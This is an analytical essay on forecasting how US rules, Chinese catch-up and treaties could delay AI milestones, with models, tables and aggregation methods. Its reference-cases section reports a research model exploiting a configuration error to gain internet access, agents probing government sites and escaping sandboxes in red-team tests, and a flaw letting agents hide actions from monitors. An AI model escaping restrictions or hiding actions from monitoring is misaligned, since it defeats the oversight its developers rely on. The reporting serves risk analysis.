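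Manifold's *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* proposes letting people bet on combinations of decisions and outcomes, so that no bet is void. The worked example would have four bets: the rule passes and the milestone arrives by 2030 (12.5%), the rule passes and the milestone doesn't arrive (12.5%), the rule fails and the milestone arrives (33%), and neither happens (42%). Dividing the first figure by the 25% chance that the rule passes gives a 50% probability of the milestone if the rule passes. This design improves forecasters' incentives but doesn't remove the confounding, because the market still implies 50% with the rule and 44% without it.

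Even a perfect score on the branch that occurs would not show that a forecaster had estimated the rule's effect correctly. The best available check is to test the same people on related events that happen often. Abaluck suggests asking about release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. For an approval rule, useful questions would include how long the next three reviews will take and whether a company will cancel a release. Someone who predicts these badly probably deserves less weight when estimating the rule's effect.

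### Published estimates

Very few people have published timelines that depend on US regulation. The table lists the judgement-based estimates by regime, along with the regimes that have none. The Metaculus dates are the deadlines for the conditions.

| Regime | Source and date | Sample | Wording | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Metaculus, before 2026 | 15 forecasters | Date of AGI, if three AI labs constrain capabilities | May 2030 if they do, April 2028 if they don't |
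| Disclosure and audit rules | None | – | – | No estimate |
| Pre-release approval | None | – | – | No estimate for a capability milestone |
| Limits on research compute | Metaculus, before 2026 | 12 forecasters | Date of AI capable of developing AI software, if the US restricts compute | July 2028 if it does, April 2027 if it doesn't |
| Limits on research (use of AI agents) | Metaculus workshop, 2023 | Five or six people per question on average | Chance that AI agents recursively improve themselves, if a rule restricts their access to AI models | 67% with the rule, 90% without |
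| Verified international agreement | None | – | – | No estimate |

There appears to be no published estimate of how far audits, approval before release or liability would delay a capability milestone. Forecasting platforms have asked how likely some of these rules are, but not what effects they would have. In Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), 47 forecasters gave a 0.1% chance of a licence requirement before 2026. In Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*, the chance of a US requirement by 2028 was 44%. Neither question has a matching timeline forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of AGI timelines reports dates that aren't conditional on any policy.

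The Metaculus estimate for compute limits is the only one that gives dates both with and without a binding US rule, and they are 15 months apart. Measured from January 2026, the assumed start of the restrictions, the milestone is about 15 months away without them and 30 months away with them, which implies a slowdown factor of 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.52 for the voluntary commitments, where the gap is 25 months.

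Neither number should carry much weight. The compute question doesn't specify how strict the limit is, so a respondent could have imagined anything from a high ceiling to a near-total ban. According to the question's background text, reproduced in Manifold's *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, restrictions could also arise from concerns about cryptocurrency or the environment. The uncertainty was also far larger than the gap between the two numbers. In an earlier version of the Metaculus forecast, the middle half of the probability for one branch ran from January 2027 to March 2040. The US imposed no restriction before 2026, so nobody can ever score the July 2028 forecast.

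The workshop estimated a probability instead of a date, but a forecaster can convert it to a rate by assuming that the chance of self-improvement is the same every month. Reducing the probability from 90% to 67% over a fixed period then means that self-improvement arrives at about 0.48 times the original rate (ln 0.33/ln 0.10). Participants also considered a ban on publishing powerful AI models openly, and gave 60% if both rules were in force. They expected the two rules to come together in most cases, so their figures, taken literally, imply that restricting access alone would lower the probability only to about 85%. Medians from so few people don't have to be consistent, so the 85% figure is a reason for caution and not a better estimate.

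All three calculations give roughly half speed. This may only mean that people think "about twice as long" when a question describes a serious restriction without saying how strict it is.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a more detailed estimate for deployment in *My AI Opinions*. He expects a gap between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the time when AI actually does half of them, with a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. He attributes much of the probability beyond three years, and almost all of the probability beyond ten, to regulation. But he mentions technical obstacles and compute shortages, not regulation, as reasons the AI itself might arrive late.

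### Reference cases

When there are no good forecasts, past delays can help. Alexander estimates that regulation delayed Waymo, the self-driving car company, by about five years. This was a delay in deployment, so it is weak evidence about how long a rule would postpone AC. Even for deployment, Waymo may be an unusually slow case. Self-driving cars need permission to operate on public roads, but Alexander expects that AI won't need government approval for some kinds of work. He thinks success in those jobs would help it win approval elsewhere.

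The training pauses of 2026 are closer to the kind of delay that matters for capability. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and also covered internal use of the frontier models (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). It was OpenAI's second pause in three months (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments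 for several weeks.

In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), 85 people gave a 2.5% chance that one of the companies would pause all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. None did by then, but OpenAI's pauses came less than a year after the deadline.

These cases show how quickly a company can fix a security problem when it decides for itself what counts as fixed. Meeting a legal requirement could take longer. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. If a rule had required their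 confirmation before training restarted, and they had worked at the same pace, the 11-day pause would have lasted more than a month.

The nearest thing to a binding US rule on a frontier model is the government's 12 June order that Anthropic suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. It restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days later, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The order didn't prohibit training, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that it also covered the company's own foreign employees. A rule restricting access to a model can therefore slow research if it excludes researchers. Nobody has published an estimate of how much research time Anthropic lost.

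### Whether the delays add up

Audits would probably slow progress by weeks at most if developers can keep working during them. Anthropic continued its research while METR's researchers spent 11 weeks there. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo described disclosure and third-party auditing as having support from both large AI developers and safety advocates, which suggests that companies expect the burden to be tolerable. This is only modest evidence, because developers may also support the package that includes the FRONTIER Act because it would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models.

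Requiring approval can slow progress much more, depending on how long each review takes and what the company may do in the meantime. Gold and Holmes (2026) report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that in May the White House considered a voluntary review of up to 90 days before each launch, while some companies preferred a shorter one, such as 14 days. Trump postponed the order because he feared it could be a "blocker". The version he signed in June allows a voluntary review of up to 30 days and expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

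The next table applies these three review periods to a company that develops a new model every six months. It shows the delay to the fourth model, which without a rule would be ready after two years.

| Review period for each model | Delay if the company develops its next model during the review | Delay if the company has to wait for approval before starting its next model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks, to release only | 2 months |
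| 30 days | 1 month, to release only | 4 months |
| 90 days | 3 months, to release only | 12 months |

If work continues during the review, only the last review delays the fourth model's release. If each model has to wait for the one before it, the reviews add up, and a 90-day review slows development to two-thirds of its normal pace. A law that required approval before internal use could lead to the second case, since developers increasingly use each model to build the next. Even then, the column probably overstates the delay, because a company could still do some research with its older models while it waited.

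Litigation and uncertainty are the other reasons to expect larger delays. WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight in 2027 and advises companies to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general. Democrats won that office in five more states in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Companies also can't read the Trump administration's unpublished framework, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes as a de facto licensing system. Conner notes that it isn't clear which models the framework covers. The June order to Anthropic didn't explain the government's specific security concern.

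These burdens can slow progress, but most don't compound. Investigations and lawsuits mainly occupy lawyers and executives, and the same staff can deal with several at once. Litigation can also shorten a delay if a company persuades a court to suspend a rule. Investment is the main exception. If uncertainty led companies to build fewer data centres every year, research compute would grow more slowly and the delay would increase over time. A forecaster who expects this should model it as lower compute growth instead of adding it to the estimate for audits or approval.

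For forecasts of AC or TED-AI, a reasonable starting point is a slowdown factor between 0.97 and 1 for audits, and about 1 for approval that covers only public release. If work on the next model must also wait for approval, the three review periods give factors of roughly 0.67 to 0.93. These ranges come from the arithmetic above and from judgement, and a well-designed survey could easily change them. Liability has no comparable case to start from, so a forecaster should try several values and see whether the final forecast changes. For a forecast of when AI displaces office workers, the delay could range from a few weeks of review to the five years that Alexander gives for Waymo.

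## How foreign developers limit the delay from a US rule

A US rule can delay American developers more than it delays AI worldwide, because a foreign developer may reach a milestone first. The world date for a milestone is the earlier of the US date, when the first American company reaches it, and the foreign date, when the first company elsewhere does. Suppose US companies would reach a milestone in month 24, and a rule postpones that to month 48. If a Chinese company reaches it in month 36, the rule delays the US date by 24 months but the world date by only 12.

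A forecaster has to know which of these dates a question is about. Metaculus's question on the first general AI system is about the world date, while a question on when a US company reaches Automated Coder (AC) is about the US date. The rule can also move the foreign date, because Chinese developers learn from American models. If the Chinese company had only older models to learn from and was delayed until month 42 as a result, the world date would move by 18 months.

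### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Analysts usually state the US lead as how long ago American models reached the capability that Chinese models have now. Catch-up time is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's capability if the leader stopped advancing. In August, the AI Futures Project put the US lead at about four to eight months but estimated China's catch-up time at about a year.

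Catching up takes longer because Chinese developers get part of their progress from American ones. They use algorithms that American companies discovered, and they use distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If US companies stopped, Chinese developers would gradually run out of things to learn from them and have to close the rest of the gap through their own research.

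Gan expresses this in an equation. Let *G* be the capability gap, *a* the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and *δ* the fraction of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. A follower that keeps pace with the leader advances by *a* + *δG* a month, so it is *G*/(*a* + *δG*) months behind. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* = *δG*/*a*

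Here *u* is the ratio of what the follower learns from the leader to what it discovers itself. The catch-up time divided by the lead is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, which equals 1 when the follower learns nothing from the leader and rises with *u*.

The AI Futures Project's two estimates therefore imply that China depends heavily on American progress. If the catch-up time is 12 months, China gets 94% of its progress from the US when the US leads by four months, 80% when it leads by six and 58% when it leads by eight. If the share were half, China would close a six-month lead in about eight months instead of 12.

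The AI Futures Project concludes that US rules can add at most a year or so of delay unless China regulates too. This estimate assumes that the US would speed up again rather than let China overtake it. It is an upper bound on how long the US could hold back and still stay ahead, and the date when advanced AI first arrives anywhere in the world might move by a different amount.

### Independent estimates of the lead

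Most independent estimates are close to the AI Futures Project's range. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model previewed in April 2026, on nine benchmarks and placed it about eight months behind leading US models. In a study that covered only cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

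The US lead may have grown since then. In November, a Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation were holding Chinese companies back, and that the gap could reach nine months. The article cites no study for that figure, and the Epoch AI comparison it does cite puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

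Other reports describe near parity. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3%. A small percentage gap can still mean a lead of many months. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. DeepSeek's score was only 5% lower, but at 15 points a year the difference is about six months of progress. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be 14%.

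Even estimates of the gap in months depend on the method. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the nearest frontier model above or below it, or fit trend lines to both countries' models, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. In July 2025, for example, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored slightly higher about three months earlier, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly lower four months earlier. The author prefers trend lines, which depend less on the date of any one release.

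Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026, but this isn't an estimate of China's lag because the comparison ignores nationality. Most published comparisons cover released models, whereas Anthropic's researchers have been using stronger unreleased ones. The US lead in research could therefore be longer than its lead in products, unless Chinese companies are holding back models that are equally far ahead of their own releases.

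### What a US halt would do to the world date

Gan's follower model starts when the US reaches AC. At that point, China is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the US halted. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project, so the model isn't independent evidence for them. In the model, these numbers imply that learning from the US closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month and accounts for 81% of China's initial progress. They also imply that China's own research runs at only 13% of the US pace at the same capability and date.

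That last figure may be too low. Because Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, the figure implies that China has 1.7% of the leader's research compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.1 with about 5% of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, and that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max with about 23%. Epoch labels the GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max figures speculative, and these estimates cover single training runs, not all research compute. But if the same percentages applied to research compute, China's own research would run at 23% to 48% of the US pace, and the catch-up time would be roughly seven to ten months.

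Gan also tests followers that rely less on the US. The most capable of these has as much compute as the leader, learns nothing from it, and is six months behind. It catches up in 4.4 months rather than six because it has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress.

The table extends these cases to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which the US would reach 18 months after AC if there were no rule. The first three columns are Gan's. The others use the same equations for a scenario in which the US stops permanently at AC while China continues.

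| Share of China's initial progress learned from the US | China's own research speed relative to the US | Catch-up time (months) | China reaches TED-AI (months after US reaches AC) | Delay in the world date (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 | 48 | 30 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 37 | 19 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 31 | 13 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 | 24 | 6 |
| None | 100% | 4.4 | 20 | 2 |

With Gan's baseline numbers, a permanent US halt delays the world's first TED-AI by much more than the time China needs to catch up. China draws level after 12 months, but then has nobody to learn from and needs another three years to reach TED-AI. If the follower has as much compute as the US, the halt delays TED-AI by less than two months. The delay therefore depends much more on how fast China could advance by itself than on whether the current lead is six months or eight.

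A cap that slows US research without stopping it can delay the world date by as much as it delays the US date. The US stays ahead if its research is at least as fast as China's would be at the same capability. In the baseline, the US could stay ahead with less than 1% of its compute in research. It would need about 9% in the third row, and 50%, its normal share, against a follower with equal compute.

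In the earlier calculations, a 10% research share delays TED-AI in the US by ten months. In the first three rows of the table, the US would still reach TED-AI first, so the world date would also move by ten months. In the fourth row, China would reach it four months before the US, so the world date would move by six months. In the last row, the world date would move by less than two months.

In Gan's baseline, the US would keep its lead if it limited research to 5% of compute and spent 25% on safety, but its safety margin would shrink because China's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 4.5 at its lowest. Better security could restore some of that margin. Halving the rate at which China learns from the US would add 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of China's research capacity would add 1.3.

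### A verified international agreement

An agreement that also binds China could delay the world date by much longer. The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could delay it by years and potentially decades. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how this might happen in a proposal called Plan A. The US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited facilities. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

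The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, so the ten years are a target rather than an estimate of what a treaty would achieve. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. A forecaster could use that range as a starting point for the regime weight. A more ambitious proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), aims to postpone superintelligence until the world has adequate safeguards, potentially for decades.

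Gan examines whether both countries would keep to a pause that begins at AC. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 unless the other detects the cheating in time, in which case the other restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating if the chance of timely detection is 32% or more, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

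Monitoring has to achieve that 32% chance before the cheater catches up, so a shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, that is enough only if the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months.

During the pause, both countries keep acquiring chips. The capability gap stays the same, but a country that cheats later has more compute. China's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. It drops below the 6.9-month threshold in month 18.9, after which the two governments would no longer agree to pay for enough monitoring. The next table shows how this date depends on Gan's assumptions.

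| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the period the model covers ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting research takes two months after cheating is detected | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
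| The US would win 55% of control in a race instead of 50% | 10.8 |
| China has as much compute as the US and learns nothing from it | Never |
| AC to TED-AI takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The cost of monitoring and the growth of compute affect the result most, while the speed of AI progress hardly affects it. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast of when a treaty would fail. The payoffs are also based on milder risks than the rest of the model uses. With the model's own 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, a US threat to restart isn't believable at first, and cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

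Chips accumulate during an agreement, as they do during a domestic pause, so the agreement delays TED-AI by less than its own length. If it ended in month 18.9 and both countries returned to full speed, the US would reach TED-AI about 27 months after AC, only nine months later than without a pause. After a 36-month pause, the US would need less than four months to get from AC to TED-AI, for a total delay of almost 22 months. A treaty that collapses early might therefore delay TED-AI no more than a lasting domestic cap would.

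Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that these stored-up chips could cause a very fast intelligence explosion even if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented one. Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". For instance, American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. This could make an agreement last much longer, but neither country has accepted anything close to it.

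Critics also doubt that the two governments could agree on terms. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a shared fear of losing control of AI wouldn't settle who keeps the technological lead or who inspects military facilities. This is a good reason to keep the regime weight low, but the delay could still be long if the countries do reach an agreement.

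A further objection is that researchers might find algorithms that need far less compute. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader thought this would probably happen under a treaty that limited only large data centres. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. A third estimated that heavy restrictions on compute supply might add 15 to 30 years of delay in many scenarios, even if algorithmic research continued. Neither figure comes from a published model, and the delay could differ by decades depending on which view is right.

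### Whether a US rule would hand the lead to China

The most common argument against domestic limits is that China would overtake the US. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports slowing down but thinks that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the argument and disputes much of its reasoning. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, goes further than Amodei. According to NDTV, he argued after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that the US can't risk slowing AI with excessive regulation.

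There is only weak evidence that China might adopt a similar rule because it also wants AI to be safe. Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026) reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September about AI-enabled cyberattacks and political rumours. But his warning was largely about hostile groups using AI against China, and he named Claude and GPT as examples of the threat. Fear of American models could just as easily lead China to develop its own faster, and top leaders have called for China to accelerate.

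There is better evidence that a US slowdown would also slow China. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers in September of extracting capabilities from American models. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third on one index in July but fell to ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models. This is consistent with a developer that can approach the frontier but doesn't set its pace, although two months is too short to prove it.

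Qian argues that China's other supposed advantages wouldn't close the gap quickly either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. These are reasons to expect a catch-up time longer than the raw lead, but they don't show that it is a full year.

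The AI Futures Project also replies that the US could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. In Gan's baseline this would work, because US research at full speed is more than seven times as fast as China's own. But the government would have to notice in time and have the legal power to lift the limit. Congress could easily take more than a year to repeal a cap written into statute, whereas a regulator could relax a cap it had set itself. The House version of the SAFE AI Act would allow a cap set by a regulator.

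Racing could also help China. The AI Futures Project points out that US companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. Slowing down could leave the US with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most, but only if companies used the time to improve security.

Fear of losing the lead also affects the probability of a rule. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead feels large enough, Congress may never pass a strict unilateral limit. A rule is also more likely to survive when the lead is wide, which is when it would delay the world date most.

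The ability to speed up again makes a halt safer for the US but shortens the delay it causes. If the US lifted a halt as soon as China drew level, the halt would last 12 months in Gan's baseline but delay TED-AI by only five months. Against a follower with equal compute, it would last 4.4 months and delay TED-AI by less than two months. In the baseline, a 10% research share would delay TED-AI by twice as much as that halt while keeping the US in the lead, so the strictest unilateral rule doesn't necessarily produce the longest delay.

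## Combining the scenarios into one forecast

Once a forecaster has a baseline, the policy regimes, their weights and their slowdowns, the last step is to average the regimes' probabilities. For any date *t*,

P(arrival by *t*) = Σ *w*ᵣ × P(arrival by *t* under regime *r*)

where *w*ᵣ is the weight of regime *r* and the weights add up to 1. Repeating the sum for every date gives the mixture forecast. Each *r* has to be a whole policy history, such as audit rules until 2030 and a cap on research compute afterwards, because the arrival date depends on every rule in force before it.

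Central banks face a similar problem when they combine economic scenarios. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, describe how Federal Reserve Board staff write alternative scenarios without saying how likely each one is. Staff at the New York Fed used judgement to weight their scenarios and combined them into a full probability distribution. Adrian and colleagues propose choosing the weights statistically, so that the mixture matches a separate forecast. They note that these weights are true probabilities only if the scenarios don't overlap, cover every possibility and come from the same model as that forecast.

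The five policy regimes meet the first two conditions by design, but a forecaster can easily violate the third. If the dates without a cap came from the AI Futures Model and the dates with a cap came from another model, part of the gap between them would reflect the models' different assumptions about technology. It is safer to start from one baseline and slow it down separately for each regime.

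### A worked example

The example below is illustrative, and its dates don't come from any forecast. Without a new rule, a milestone is equally likely to arrive at 2028.0, 2028.5, 2029.5, 2031.5 or 2035.5, where 2028.0 means the start of 2028 and 2028.5 the middle. There is a 20% chance that a rule takes effect at the start of 2030 and halves the speed of progress from then on. The 20% is rounded from the 19% that the earlier probability tree gave for a cap on research compute. In the other 80% of cases, current rules continue and cause no further slowdown.

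The rule can't affect the three dates before 2030. In the fourth future, 1.5 years of progress remain when the rule starts, and they take three years at half speed, so the date moves from 2031.5 to 2033.0. In the fifth, 5.5 years remain, so the date moves from 2035.5 to 2041.0.

The chance of arrival by the start of 2032 is therefore 80% without the rule and 60% with it. The formula gives 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60%, or 76%. The rule delays arrival by 1.5 years in one of the five futures, by 5.5 years in another, and not at all in the other three, for an average of 1.4 years. Multiplying by the 20% weight gives a mean delay of 0.28 years, a little over three months. The median arrival date stays at 2029.5.

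### Why medians can't be averaged

The median doesn't move because the middle date comes before the rule starts. Even a permanent ban from 2030 would leave it at 2029.5.

Averaging the regimes' medians can also give a wrong answer. If the rule instead starts at the beginning of 2028, the median under the rule moves to 2031.0. The weighted average of the two medians is then 2029.8, but the median of the combined forecast stays at 2029.5 until the rule's weight passes 50%, when it jumps to 2031.0.

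Averaging medians is a special case of averaging quantiles, the dates by which each forecast reaches a given probability. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes quantile averaging as averaging the curves horizontally and the mixture formula as averaging them vertically. Both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles tends to produce a narrower forecast. In the original example, averaging quantiles would change the last two dates to 2031.8 and 2036.6. The mean delay would still be 0.28 years, but the chance of arrival by the start of 2032 would stay at 80%, and the 4% chance of arrival after 2037 would disappear.

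*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates two ways of averaging forecasts with a pair of bell curves centred on 1 and 3. Averaging their probabilities keeps both peaks, whereas averaging their quantiles produces a single peak in between. If one curve were the forecast with a strict cap and the other the forecast without one, the single peak could fall on a date that is unlikely in both cases.

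There are good reasons not to average probabilities in other problems. *An optimal method to combine results from different experiments* (2009) argues that averaging ignores how precise each laboratory's result is, and gives no extra weight to agreement when two laboratories independently find nearly the same thing. *Forecast combinations* also cites evidence that averaging quantiles works better when individual forecasts have large biases.

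These arguments concern several estimates of the same quantity. They might justify averaging the quantiles of two people's no-slowdown forecasts, although *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) warns that the result can be too narrow if each forecast is already overconfident. But only one of the possible policy regimes will happen, so the forecaster has to average the probabilities in the regimes' forecasts instead of their quantiles.

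### Start date, repeal and strictness

The next table changes the rule while keeping its weight at 20%. The last column is the mean delay in the combined forecast.

| Rule | Arrival dates under the rule | Median under the rule | Mean delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed from 2030 | 2028.0, 2028.5, 2029.5, 2033.0, 2041.0 | 2029.5 | 0.28 |
| Half speed from 2028 | 2028.0, 2029.0, 2031.0, 2035.0, 2043.0 | 2031.0 | 0.52 |
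| Half speed from 2030, repealed at the start of 2033 | 2028.0, 2028.5, 2029.5, 2033.0, 2037.0 | 2029.5 | 0.12 |
| Quarter speed from 2030 | 2028.0, 2028.5, 2029.5, 2036.0, 2052.0 | 2029.5 | 0.84 |
| Quarter speed from 2030, repealed at the start of 2033 | 2028.0, 2028.5, 2029.5, 2033.75, 2037.75 | 2029.5 | 0.18 |
| Complete halt from 2030, repealed at the start of 2033 | 2028.0, 2028.5, 2029.5, 2034.5, 2038.5 | 2029.5 | 0.24 |

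Starting two years earlier almost doubles the mean delay, because the rule now affects four of the five futures and has longer to act in each. Repeal in 2033 cuts the delay by more than half. Three years at half speed means losing 1.5 years of progress, so the delay cannot exceed 1.5 years in any future.

Strictness matters a great deal if the rule is permanent, since cutting progress to a quarter of its speed instead of half triples the delay. But repealing the stricter rule after three years would remove almost four-fifths of the delay it causes. A complete halt that lasted three years would cause less delay on average than a permanent half-speed rule. Forecasters should therefore study when a bill's limits start and how long they are likely to last as carefully as they study how strict the limits are.

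The AI Futures Project expects domestic rules to have "a fairly limited shelf-life" in any case, because other countries would catch up. The repeal figures may be too high for a cap on research compute, since companies could partly catch up after repeal.

### Regimes that change at elections

In practice, a rule might pass in 2029, weaken after one election and return after the next. Five regimes that can change every year produce almost ten million possible histories over a decade, too many to list by hand. A simulation samples them instead:

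1. Draw a baseline path, which is one possible course of AI progress without a slowdown. It includes the milestone's date and AI's capability at each earlier date. Measure the progress required in full-speed years, so that a milestone due at 2035.5 is 5.5 full-speed years away at the start of 2030.
2. Draw the regime year by year. Each year's probabilities depend on the regime already in force and on who controls Congress and the presidency, so draw the election results first.
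3. Accumulate progress by multiplying each year by the slowdown factor of its regime. A year at half speed adds half a full-speed year.
4. Record the arrival date when the total reaches the amount required, then start again with a new baseline path.

The combined probability for any date is the share of runs in which the milestone has arrived by then. With 10,000 runs, random variation changes a probability by less than about one percentage point, but more runs would not correct bad inputs. To estimate the delay, the forecaster compares each run's arrival date with the date on the same baseline path without a slowdown. This isolates the effect of the rules because everything else is identical.

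In a run where the baseline date is 2035.5 and the half-speed rule starts in 2030, AI makes 1.5 of the required 5.5 years of progress by the end of 2032. If the winners of the 2032 elections repeal the rule at the start of 2033, the remaining four years of progress take place at full speed and the milestone arrives at 2037.0.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance of repeal at that point. The mean delay is then 0.20 years, halfway between the permanent and repealed cases. Suppose also that, if the rule isn't already in force, there is a 10% chance that the new government introduces it in 2033 and keeps it. This would matter only in the slowest future, where it would move the date from 2035.5 to 2038.0, adding 0.04 years to the mean delay. The total is 0.24 years, close to the 0.28 of the simple example, but it now accounts for repeal and late introduction.

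A constant slowdown factor is too simple for some rules. With limits on compute, for example, the slowdown changes as chips accumulate, so the third step should use an equation such as Gan's or that of Whitfill and colleagues. Forecasts of the world date also need a foreign arrival date in each run, and the chance of repeal should then rise as foreign developers catch up.

### When faster AI makes regulation more likely

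The weights so far are the same whether AI advances quickly or slowly, but they should probably differ. Mother Jones reports that warnings from AI safety researchers became far more urgent after METR's report on Anthropic, and that some sceptics partly changed their minds. The same news could both lead a forecaster to expect earlier dates and make a strict law more likely, although the AI safety community is small and doesn't control Congress. In the Metaculus forecasts described earlier, compute restrictions were also more likely if AI advanced quickly.

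The forecaster can make the chance of a new rule in each simulated year rise with the capability AI has reached. In a simple version, the 2030 rule has a 30% chance in the fastest of the five futures, and the chance drops by five percentage points with each slower future, to 10% in the slowest. The average is still 20%, but the mean delay falls from 0.28 years to about 0.16, because the rule is now most likely in futures where the milestone has already arrived and least likely in the one where it could cause the longest delay. The chance that the milestone arrives by the start of 2032 is 77%.

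The mixture formula still works, but its forecasts have to change. The milestone arrives by the start of 2032 in 75% of the futures in which the rule passes and in 77.5% of the others. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives the 77%. The 2.5-point gap greatly understates the rule's effect, for the same reason that a conditional forecast can mislead. Of the futures in which the rule passes, 90% would have reached the milestone by then without it, so the rule lowers the chance in those futures by 15 points.

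Capability can also trigger a rule directly. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin at roughly Automated Coder (AC). But the group warns that a plan to wait until AC might fail because the government changes its mind, or because AI passes more dangerous milestones before people agree that AC has arrived. The simulation can represent these risks with a probability that the trigger fails and a lag between AC and the start of the rule.

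### Common errors

Five errors can occur even when every input is reasonable. The table shows how to recognise each one, using the worked example.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Reporting only the median | The forecast is 2029.5 with or without the rule, although the chance of arrival by the start of 2032 has fallen from 80% to 76% |
| Delaying milestones already passed | The forecast changes before the rule could have had any effect. Adding the average delay of 1.4 years to every date under the rule would lower the chance of arrival by the start of 2030 from 60% to 56% |
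| Treating regimes as permanent | A few very late dates produce most of the mean delay. The 2041.0 date accounts for almost four-fifths of the 0.28 years |
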